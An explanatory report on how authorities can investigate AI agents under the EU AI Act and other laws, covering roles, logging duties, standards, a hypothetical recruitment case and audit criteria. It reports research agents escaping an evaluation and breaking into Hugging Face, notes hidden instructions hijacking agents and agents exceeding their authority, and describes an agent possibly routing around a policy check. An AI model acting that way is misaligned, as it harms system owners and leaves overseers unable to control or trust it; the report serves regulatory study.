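# Enforcing the law on AI agents: records, inspections, audits and penalties

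## AI agents, the organisations behind them and the authorities that oversee them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using other software, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to answer customers, write program code, process invoices and screen job applications. When an agent breaks the law or harms someone, a public authority has to establish what happened, which organisation is responsible and what remedy is appropriate. Regulators have long done this for banks, factories and websites. With agents, several companies often hold the evidence, and the agent may have completed thousands of actions before anyone investigates.

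An AI agent does more than a chatbot, which returns text to the person who typed a question. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) list five features of an agent: it breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses outside programs, carries out intermediate steps without asking for approval of each one, changes something outside itself (for example, by sending an email or altering a database) and adjusts its plan to the results. They regard the use of outside programs as the critical difference between an agent and a language model on its own.

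The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, distinguishes five levels of autonomy in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The lowest level, the "tool", does only what its user asks in the moment. The middle level, the "operator", completes a bounded task from start to finish once a person has authorised it. The highest level, the "autonomous actor", manages resources and improves itself with little human help.

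The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the Act still covers them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model, which can be used for many tasks and on which others build products. The agent as a whole usually counts as an AI system. The Act's rules for models and its rules for systems can therefore both apply to one agent. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

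### How a tool call works

Agents act through tool calls. A tool call is one request by an agent to another program, for example to query a database, send an email or make a payment. Most agents consist of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which engineers call the wrapper or scaffolding.

Suppose an agent has to arrange a job interview. The wrapper sends the model the task and a list of the available tools, which are a calendar and an email service. The model returns text that names a tool and specifies a request, such as looking up the recruiter's free hours on Tuesday. The wrapper passes the request to the calendar service and includes the result in the next text it sends to the model. The model then returns another request, perhaps to email the candidate. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the wrapper reaches a limit its makers set.

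The model does not operate a tool such as a calendar itself. It recommends an action, and the wrapper, the software around the model, activates the tool. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the wrapper is therefore responsible for accepting the model's recommendation and for accepting or rejecting the tool's reply. Because a program cannot pay a fine, an authority following this argument would hold whoever built or runs the wrapper responsible.

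The same arrangement affects who can hold which records. The company that runs the model can keep the model's inputs and outputs, and the calendar company can keep the request it received, but only the wrapper handles both. Many agents also have a memory, a store of earlier actions and results, so one wrong reply from a tool can influence decisions hours later.

### One task, many organisations

The model usually comes from a laboratory such as OpenAI or Anthropic. A software vendor adds the wrapper, the instructions and the connections to tools, and sells the product to other organisations. Under the AI Act, the laboratory is the provider of the model and the vendor is the provider of the AI system. A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under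 its own authority. Nannini and colleagues stress that the model and the agent are regulated separately, with different duties, even where one company makes both.

Outside services add more parties. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes a company whose analyst agent sends queries to a second agent, which retrieves information from internal services, a fraud-scoring service and a database of regulations. Both agents run in a cloud provider's data centre and depend on models that they do not host. When the second agent belongs to another company, the first company may know nothing about it beyond its replies. The delegation chain is the sequence from the person who gave the task, through each agent and service, to the final action. It can extend to systems that nobody allowed the agent to enter, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in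 July 2026.

Knowledge is divided along the same lines. According to Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a developer knows its model's limitations and failures but not how customers will use it, while the user understands the use but may not know about the failures. The companies between them adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs, and are often smaller and less technically capable than the developer. The person at the end of the chain experiences the result but had no part in producing it.

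Putting the whole burden on the laboratory would only partly work, even though the laboratory has the most expertise and this would be simplest for an authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that some risks, such as a model reproducing sensitive training data, are easier to control in the model than in every product that uses it. Other risks arise only once a vendor combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting, and the laboratory cannot fully anticipate them.

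### A recruitment agent in January 2028

A hypothetical case illustrates the difficulties. In January 2028, an employer in one EU country advertises several hundred jobs and screens the applicants with a recruitment agent bought from a vendor in another EU country. The agent runs on a general-purpose model from an American laboratory. It collects applications from a job board and sends each applicant's answers to an American assessment company's agent, which returns an evaluation.

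The recruitment agent in the example is realistic. Nannini and colleagues describe agents that screen CVs against the job requirements, rank candidates, schedule interviews and draft rejection emails, and that connect to calendars, email and the employer's own staff database. The AI Act lists this use as high-risk, so the Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to it. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, the duties for recruitment systems apply from 2 December 2027, but systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The vendor in the example first sold its agent in mid-December 2027, so the duties apply.

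The agent works from six on a Friday evening until eight on Sunday evening. In those 50 hours it handles 10,000 applications, or 200 an hour. It takes 12 recorded actions for each, including fetching the application, querying the model, consulting the assessment agent, entering a decision in the employer's database and emailing the applicant. That makes 120,000 actions, an average of one every 1.5 seconds.

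During the weekend, the assessment agent's replies change. The recruitment agent keeps working as before and rejects 1,800 people whom it should have passed to a human recruiter under the employer's own criteria. At 200 applications an hour, this takes at least nine hours. An investigator would have to find out whether the fault lies with the assessment company, the vendor whose software accepted the new replies, or the employer that left the agent unsupervised for the weekend.

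### Who could investigate

Two kinds of authority enforce the AI Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities supervise most AI systems. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* explains that every EU country must appoint at least one such national authority, and that anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to it.

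The amending regulation gave the AI Office exclusive competence over most AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the start of this competence, and of the powers that come with it, to 2 August 2026. In the recruitment case, the laboratory and the vendor are separate companies, so national authorities supervise the agent and the AI Office supervises only the model. If the laboratory sold the recruitment agent itself, the AI Office would supervise the laboratory for both the model and the agent, while the employer would stay under its national authority. A national authority that suspected the laboratory of a breach could then ask the AI Office to step in, and the AI Office would have up to four months to say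 whether it intended to act.

The Act applies to providers that place systems or models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. The vendor and the laboratory are therefore both legally within reach, despite their foreign addresses.

Other authorities enforce older laws that apply whether or not an AI system is involved. The table shows which part of the recruitment case each authority could examine.

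| Authority | Its field | Possible question in the recruitment case |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | General-purpose models, and agents from the same company or group as their model | Whether the laboratory met its duties for the model |
| National market surveillance authorities | Most other AI systems and the organisations that use them | Whether the vendor's product and the employer's use of it met the high-risk rules |
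| Data protection authorities | Personal data, including significant decisions that software makes alone | Whether the employer could lawfully reject people this way |
| Consumer regulators | Misleading or unfair treatment of consumers | Whether the job board misled its users about how employers would assess them |
| Competition regulators | Collusion and abuse of market power | Whether rival employers shared pay data through the same assessment agent |
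| Financial regulators | Banks, insurers and investment firms | Usually none, even if the employer is a bank |
| US Federal Trade Commission | Unfair or deceptive business practices | Whether the American companies made false claims about their products |
| US state attorneys general | State law, including consumer protection | Whether the companies broke state law in dealing with that state's residents |

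The entry for financial regulators is based on *Article 74*, the AI Act's provision on market surveillance, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A financial supervisor takes over enforcing the high-risk rules only where a system's use is directly connected with financial services. This would cover a bank's credit-scoring agent but most likely not its recruitment agent.

Several authorities may be able to investigate the same events. The DRCF illustrates this with a retailer's customer assistant. The UK data protection regulator could examine the assistant's automated credit decisions, and the financial regulator could examine its insurance recommendations. If the assistant searched several websites, the communications regulator might have to treat it as a search service. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which regulates competition and consumer protection, could examine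 whether it obstructed refunds or steered customers away from rivals. All four regulators agree that existing UK law applies to agents. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2026), the CMA's position is that consumer law applies in the same way whether a human or an agent engages in the conduct.

### Four kinds of power

An authority's powers determine what it can achieve, and they fall into four kinds. One is the power to require records, including logs, which a system makes automatically as events happen. This power has to operate before anything goes wrong, because nobody can later produce a log that the system never made. Legislators usually exercise it through general rules, but an authority may also be able to order a particular company to preserve the records it has. The AI Office can do so for the systems it supervises.

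An authority with the power to demand evidence can make a company hand over the evidence it already has. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to a provider's documentation and to the data sets used to develop a high-risk system, where their tasks require it. Source code is harder to get, because the authority must show that it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and that tests and checks using the provider's data and documents were not enough to decide this.

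An investigator who has only documents depends on the company's own account of its system. The power to inspect or test the system reduces that dependence. Under the European Union's amending regulation, AI Office officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms for the length of an inspection. They may also order access to the AI system and appoint outside experts to help examine it. The right of entry applies only within the EU, so in the recruitment case it would not cover the laboratory's American offices.

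Finally, an authority may be able to fine a company, order it to correct a fault or take its product off the market. These sanctions also support the authority's other powers. For example, a company that ignores a binding information request from the AI Office may have to pay up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover for each day until it complies.

### Three obstacles

Officials wrote most of these powers with a single company and a fairly stable product in mind. Agents strain them in three ways.

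AI agents' actions involve several organisations. The DRCF calls this the "many hands problem", in which accountability is split among the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. In the recruitment case, the employer has the rejection emails, the vendor has the agent's logs, and the laboratory has the model's inputs and outputs. Only the assessment company can say what changed in its own agent.

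Speed is another obstacle. "Agents operate at machine pace while assurance runs at human speed," said Kate Jones, the DRCF's chief executive, as reported by the accountants' institute ICAEW in *Can AI agents create regulatory compliance risks?* (2026). When the employer's recruiters return on Monday morning, all 1,800 rejections are already in the applicants' inboxes. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the event stops working as a way to manage risk. That is persuasive for prevention, though a late investigation can still secure compensation or a change in the product.

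Even an authority with full powers and plenty of time may find it hard to reconstruct what happened. Older software normally gives the same output for the same input, so an investigator can run it again. An agent's output can vary from run to run, and it depends on outside services that change. If an investigator resubmitted one of the 1,800 applications in March and the agent accepted it, that would not show why the agent rejected the same person in January. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve the problem either. Reed and colleagues point out that a language model will give a plausible explanation with no necessary connection to the truth.

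## Deciding which law applies and who answers for the agent

Before an authority uses its powers, it has to know which rules applied to the agent at the time and which company had to follow them. Under the AI Act, officials can settle this in four steps. They ask whether the suspected fault lies in the general-purpose model or in the system around it, whether the system has a high-risk use, whether the duties for that use had started to apply, and which company was the provider and which the deployer. Mistakes at this stage cause problems later. For example, if the employer in the recruitment case has legally become the agent's provider, an authority that treats it as a deployer will ask it for the wrong documents.

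### Model or system

The AI Office would deal with a fault in the laboratory's model, and a national authority would deal with a fault in the vendor's agent. The European Commission distinguishes models from AI systems by the interface, so once a company gives people some means of using a model, the result is an AI system. The Commission avoids a firmer rule for agents because the law does not define them and people use the word "agent" for quite different products.

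The laboratory's duties are stricter for more capable models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. According to the definition attached to *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, systemic risk comes from the most capable models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Commission says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. A laboratory that trains its model to work well in agents may therefore take on heavier duties.

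A vendor can also become the provider of a model by altering it, though the European Commission's *General FAQ* limits this to exceptional cases. The test, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is whether the alteration took about a third of the computing power that went into the original model. A vendor that trains a large model further on a few thousand old job applications would use a tiny fraction of that, so the laboratory would remain the model's only provider.

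Some rules for AI systems apply to agents whatever their use. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, and the Commission thinks compliance may require safeguards in an agent's design. People who deal with an agent must also be able to learn that it is an AI system. Nannini and colleagues extend this requirement to everyone the agent's actions affect, which would include an applicant who receives its email without having chosen to use it.

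### High-risk uses and agents without a fixed purpose

A system is high-risk if it serves a use on the Act's list, such as recruitment or credit scoring, or if it is a safety component of certain regulated products. In 2026 the European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude software that serves only convenience or efficiency, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The definition would cover an agent that controls a lift's emergency brake, but normally not one that books the lift's maintenance visits.

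For the listed uses, classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which *Article 2*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". Evidence of that purpose comes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. The recruitment agent is easy to classify because the vendor sells it to screen applicants.

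A provider can argue that a system with a listed use poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then document that assessment before selling the system and, as the law firm Cooley points out, still register it in an EU database. A tool that only finds free interview slots might qualify, but an agent that ranks people would not, because the Act always treats profiling individuals in a listed use as high-risk.

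Suppose the employer had instead bought a general office agent that can operate any program on a computer. Its vendor advertises it for "everyday work", but a recruiter tells it to read the applications and reject the weakest half. The effect on applicants is the same as with the specialised product, but an authority that read only the vendor's brochure would conclude the agent was not high-risk.

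Nannini and colleagues argue that the duties that apply to an agent depend on what it does, so the same model with the same tools brings the full high-risk duties when it screens CVs but only transparency duties when it summarises meeting notes. They advise providers to list every action, data flow, connected system and affected person before classifying an agent. A company that sells an agent for any task cannot finish such a list. They recommend that it either block high-risk uses, both by contract and by technical means, or design the agent for the most demanding misuse it can foresee.

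That is prudent advice for a provider, but an authority still has to apply a definition that depends on what the provider intended. The provider's marketing can prove that intention. If its website shows a recruiter sorting CVs with the agent, the provider will find it hard to argue that it never intended this use, even if its terms forbid it. If the provider excluded recruitment and blocked obvious attempts to use the agent for it, responsibility can move to the employer.

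Officials have had little guidance on the cases in between. In June 2026 the AI Office was still writing guidelines on high-risk classification and on the division of responsibility, according to the Brussels think tank CERRE in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The amended Act uses the phrase "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the technologies that an outside assessor may check. The entry does not define the term or affect whether an agent is high-risk.

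### When the duties begin

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities. The rest of the timetable is mostly unchanged.

| Rules | Apply from |
|---|---|
| Bans, including the ban on harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
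| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) |

The exemption for systems already on the market covers a whole product line. It depends on when the provider first sold or supplied one unit of that type and model in the EU. If the recruitment vendor had sold a single copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the same design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Vendors therefore have a reason to make a first sale before the deadline. Older systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030.

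A significant change to the design also ends the exemption. This rule will be hard to apply to agents because vendors often replace the model, rewrite the instructions or add tools, and the amending regulation does not list which changes are significant. An authority would need the vendor's version history to compare the agent's design on the deadline with its design on the day of the incident.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

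The vendor, as provider, must build the recruitment agent to meet the high-risk requirements and check that it does before selling it. The employer, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions and assign competent people to oversee the agent. Under *Article 25*, as the European Commission publishes it, an employer takes over the provider's duties if it does any of three things.

It may put its own name or trademark on a high-risk agent, although the two companies can agree by contract to divide the duties differently. It may make a substantial modification to the agent. Or it may change the purpose of an ordinary AI system so that it becomes high-risk, as with the office agent that a recruiter uses to reject applicants. It is unclear whether one typed instruction is enough to change an agent's purpose. A standing instruction in the agent's settings, or a company procedure that tells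 recruiters to use the agent this way, would be much better evidence of a changed purpose.

A substantial modification is a change that affects a system's compliance or purpose and that the provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment, the check before sale. An agent's behaviour can change while it runs as well as when somebody installs an update, and Nannini and colleagues consider which of these runtime changes count as substantial modifications. Choosing among tools in a documented catalogue does not count if the provider foresaw and tested it. Continued learning after sale may count if the model changes in ways that the assessment did not anticipate. They find it hardest to judge an agent that develops new patterns of tool use, or whose stored memories gradually alter its decisions. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its provider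 cannot trace such drift.

The recruitment case fits these categories poorly because neither the employer nor the vendor changed anything; only the assessment agent's replies changed. An authority would do better to ask whether the vendor's conformity assessment had allowed for changes in outside services. If it had not, the vendor may have breached its duties as provider, and the authority would not need to prove that anybody modified the agent.

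When responsibility moves to the employer, the original vendor stops being the provider of that system. It must still help the new provider, which includes handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failures, and giving access for tests. But the vendor has no such duty if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of a general office agent could therefore leave an employer with a provider's duties but without the documents needed to fulfil them. The employer would then be the correct party for an authority to pursue, but could supply little of the evidence.

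The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with the companies that supply its models, tools and services, specifying the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. In the recruitment case, the vendor should have one agreement with the laboratory and another with the assessment company. An authority that obtained both early would learn who had promised to give notice of changes.

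The assessment company may have duties of its own. Evaluating job candidates is a listed high-risk use, and the Act covers providers outside the EU when people use their system's output there. The company could therefore be the provider of a second high-risk system, unless it had supplied the same design in the EU before 2 December 2027.

### Laws that apply before the high-risk duties

If the same weekend had happened in January 2027, the high-risk rules would not have applied to anyone involved. The rejected applicants would still have had legal protection, because the AI Act leaves data protection and consumer law intact and lets countries protect workers more strongly.

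Data protection law would most help the 1,800 applicants whom the agent rejected by email while no recruiter was at work. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. Explicit consent is one exception, but an employer that relies on it must let applicants reach a human and contest the result. The rejected applicants would have a strong complaint against the employer.

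The assessment company might be liable too. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to the assessment company's evaluation if the recruitment agent based its rejections largely on it.

Equality law prohibits discrimination in recruitment on grounds such as sex, race, disability and age, including neutral rules that put one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. For example, if the new evaluations marked people down for gaps in their careers, women might fail more often than men. Applicants would need evidence of that pattern, but they would not have to show that anyone intended it or explain how the model worked. The employer would then have to justify the rule.

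Consumer law is less useful here, because an employer recruiting staff is not selling them anything. It could apply to the job board's claims about its own service. Nannini and colleagues also list the EU's revised product liability rules, which from late 2026 make companies strictly liable for defective AI systems. Those rules provide compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a missed job interview.

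### Can a company blame its agent?

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian small-claims tribunal heard a version of the argument that software should be legally responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt, who had to fly to a grandmother's funeral, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger could travel first and claim the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

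Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

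The ruling does not bind other courts, and the facts were simple. One company ran the website, the chatbot only gave information, and Moffatt had a screenshot of the answer. The tribunal did not have to divide responsibility between an airline and a software supplier. The case is still useful against a company that presents its agent as an independent actor, and regulators elsewhere have taken a position similar to the tribunal's.

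The UK regulators' joint paper of 31 March 2026 discusses how agents may develop and creates no new duties. It identifies risks such as collusion between pricing agents, excessive collection of personal data and hidden instructions that hijack an agent. Reed Smith concludes from this and related guidance that a company stays accountable for a system it buys from someone else. On that view, a British employer could not answer a complaint about the recruitment agent by pointing to the vendor. In separate guidance, the Competition and Markets Authority expects businesses to tell customers about an agent where this could affect their decisions, to have people review its performance regularly and to correct faults quickly. The data protection regulator began consulting on guidance for automated decisions on the same day as the joint paper.

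Singapore has set out the division of work in more detail. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, recommends that organisations limit an agent's access and autonomy before use, name the people accountable for it, add technical controls and give users the information they need to act responsibly. It also recommends defined tasks for managers, product teams, security staff and users, and contracts that specify what model developers and tool suppliers must do. The framework is voluntary, so an authority cannot penalise a company for ignoring it, but a company that followed it would have a record of who was supposed to do what.

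South Korea and China have binding rules that can cover agents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires companies to tell users in advance when a product relies on generative or high-impact AI. Recruitment can count as a high-impact use, which requires risk management, human oversight and record-keeping. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make companies that offer it to the public responsible for the content it produces. Some services also need a security assessment, and since September 2025 providers have had to label AI-generated content. The 2023 measures mostly don't apply to agents that a Chinese company uses only internally.

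### Models that a laboratory never released

All the products in the recruitment case are on the market. The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a harder case because its main driver, according to OpenAI, was an internal research model that the company had never placed on the market (The Next Web, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*). The AI Office has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers consider testing to be outside the Act's reach.

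The argument that the EU AI Act does not cover unreleased models starts with Article 2(8), under which the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose model similarly excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release, as IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, notes in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. A legal commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), adds that the definition of a provider also depends on placing a model on the market. Read together, these provisions mean that an unreleased model is not legally a general-purpose model, that its maker is not a provider and that the Act's duties never begin. The commentary describes this as a structural gap in a law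 written with finished products in mind.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The word "sole" makes this exemption a weak defence for a commercial laboratory. A company that tests a model in order to sell it later, or whose staff use it to write the company's software, also has other purposes.

The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". OpenAI's agents reached real servers, but the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data, and an accidental escape from a closed environment does not fit that description well. OpenAI's own timeline makes it harder to argue that the escape was an accident. The Next Web reports that an internal team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet, and that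 staff let the evaluation continue after another alert in June. The AI Office could argue that OpenAI was by then knowingly running a test with access to the outside world.

The case for applying the Act rests mainly on *Article 55*, which, in the text published by RGPD, requires providers to assess and reduce the systemic risks that "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of their models may create. If the duty covered only what happens after release, the word "development" would add nothing. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) cites the code of practice that laboratories can sign to show compliance. The code calls for risk assessment along "the entire model lifecycle" and allows signatories to continue developing a model only if they find its risks acceptable. According to the legal information service Lexis+, the Commission has also accepted that some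 duties concern the development stage, including the duty to document training and testing.

This works well for a model that eventually goes on sale, since the laboratory then becomes a provider and has to show that it dealt with the risks of earlier testing. Article 55 alone does not cover a model that the laboratory never releases, because the duty falls on "providers", and the definitions again require a release.

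Supporters of the wider reading therefore rely on internal use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) treats a model as placed on the market if the provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. Purely internal processes are exempt, but not if the model poses systemic risk. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo concludes that internal use brings a model under the Act unless the model's only purpose is scientific research, and that testing before such use falls outside the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

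The Commission's position has two weaknesses. It rests on a recital, an explanatory passage that helps to interpret the Act but cannot override its articles. Also, a model used only by staff in San Francisco may never have entered service "in the Union". Pistillo treats the question as open and contrasts the Act with California's Senate Bill 53, which explicitly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use.

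The Hugging Face case may therefore depend on facts that only OpenAI can supply. The AI Office would have a good argument against the exemption if OpenAI later sold a version of the research model, because the tests would then be part of developing a released product. It would also have one if European staff had used the model for ordinary work. If OpenAI only tested the model in the United States and then abandoned it, the exemption would probably hold. Even then, Article 2(8) requires research to comply with other applicable EU law. Data protection authorities could investigate any personal data that the agents took, and prosecutors could consider national laws against computer intrusion, though those laws often require proof that a person intended the break-in.

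## Deciding what an agent must record

When the vendor's engineers designed the recruitment agent, they decided which of its actions it would log and in how much detail. That decision limits what any authority can establish about the January weekend. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to produce logs and companies to store them for a minimum period, but it leaves most of the logs' content to the provider.

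### The AI Act's logging duties

Under *Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify when the system poses a risk or undergoes a substantial modification. They must also help the provider monitor the product after sale and the deployer monitor it in use. According to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*, notes that staff write by hand do not count because the system has to generate the record itself.

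Article 12 lists compulsory fields for only one use, remote biometric identification, which includes cameras that search a crowd for a wanted face. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. No such list applies to recruitment agents, so an authority that considers a vendor's logs too sparse has to show that they fail to serve one of the Act's purposes, for example because nobody could have used them to notice that the agent had begun to reject suitable people.

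Article 19, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to store the logs under their control, and Article 26, in the European Commission's text, requires the same of deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions store them with the documentation that financial law already requires.

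If the recruitment agent runs on the vendor's servers and the employer sees only a dashboard, the vendor controls most of the logs. The laboratory's record of the model's inputs and outputs appears to fall outside both articles, because the laboratory is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. The vendor would have to negotiate access to that record in its contract with the laboratory.

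Employers may also struggle to find the logs they do control. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover the AI systems in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. An authority could check this with little effort by asking the employer for every log entry about one named applicant.

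### The unfinished standards

Technical standards should supply some of the missing detail. A provider that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the matching requirement of the Act. Two draft standards deal with logs. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European standard that builds on it and links it to Article 12. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and prEN 18229-1 the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment. The standards database StandICT.eu, in *Artificial intelligence*, still lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft.

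The European draft now covers only logging in its May 2026 version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Nannini and colleagues had listed it as also covering transparency and human oversight. It has separate clauses on events that may indicate a hazard, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that help the deployer monitor the system. Another clause covers continually reassessing which events to log, which suits agents whose tools and memory change after sale.

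CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have shortened their procedure because the AI standards are late. If the enquiry is positive, they can skip the formal vote and leave reviewers' comments for the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). A standard is therefore more likely to be ready before the recruitment duties begin in December 2027, but the first edition may contain problems that reviewers have already pointed out.

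The German engineering association VDE summarised an earlier draft of the international standard in *EU AI Act* (2025). That draft required logs of routine operation, automated monitoring and human intervention. The information to log included times, component identifiers, error codes, severity, retries, fallbacks and escalation. The draft prescribed no fixed format, though an annex offered a sample data structure.

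Much of this list concerns errors, but the recruitment agent had no technical errors. The assessment agent returned valid replies, the vendor's software accepted them, and the emails went out. The weekend would look normal in a log that recorded errors in detail but ordinary replies only as "successful". An authority should therefore check whether the vendor logged the content of ordinary replies.

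### What other regulators expect

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, made agents a new focus of its 2026 oversight report. It defines them as programs "capable of autonomously performing and completing tasks on behalf of a user", according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). FINRA warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority their user meant to give them, or mishandle sensitive data. It also warns that complicated, multi-step tasks can make outcomes hard to trace or explain, which makes auditing harder.

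FINRA handles record-keeping for AI agents through duties that brokerages already have. The law firm Snell & Wilmer argues in *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that a brokerage's duties to supervise its business and keep books and records change materially once an AI system can act as well as generate text. The main difference from the AI Act is that the Act makes the provider build logging into the product, while FINRA places the duty on the brokerage that uses it.

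*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) finds that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and complete enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions. It cites a Chinese framework under which operators should log both system and user activity. The finding overstates what European law requires, since Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not mention tampering and requires only traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose".

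A company can log every tool call and still be unable to explain a decision. Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents they deployed to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. The tool calls were logged, but nobody could trace them to the customers' cases. An outdated policy in the agents' document store had also caused them to demand checks that some customers no longer needed. The company found its most consequential failures through internal audit, not simulated attacks. Guda and colleagues concluded that messages between agents were more important evidence than individual calls to a model. Their account covers a single deployment, but they had little reason to exaggerate failures in their own system.

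### Five conditions for a defensible audit

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a record must contain for an auditor to defend a conclusion about an agent. The auditor must be able to establish what the agent did, in what context, whether the action broke a rule, who was responsible and how trustworthy the evidence is. Each of these depends on a separate condition, and the paper proposes measures for those conditions.

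| Condition | Auditor's question | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the record; share of the necessary fields kept for each recorded action |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the task's phases in the record; amount of activity missing from it |
| Policy checkability | Did the agent follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can decide; delay between a violation and its discovery |
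| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete delegation chain; average length of the chain that an auditor can recover |
| Evidence integrity | Is the record trustworthy? | Strength of protection against later changes; time needed to verify it |

One measure of action recoverability detects missing actions, and the other detects missing fields. Suppose that all 12 actions for an application matter and that an auditor needs six fields to understand each one. If the log lists all 12 actions but keeps only three fields for each, it scores 100% for actions and 50% for fields. If it omits three actions but keeps all six fields for the rest, it scores 75% for actions and 100% for fields. A vendor that advertised only the score for actions could make an almost useless log look complete.

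Lifecycle coverage concerns the events around an action, such as retries, approvals and handovers to another agent. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and then obtains human approval. If the record shows only the sent email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent worked normally or found a way around the check. Nian and colleagues measure both the share of phases recorded and the amount of missing activity, because a missing phase might contain one step or many.

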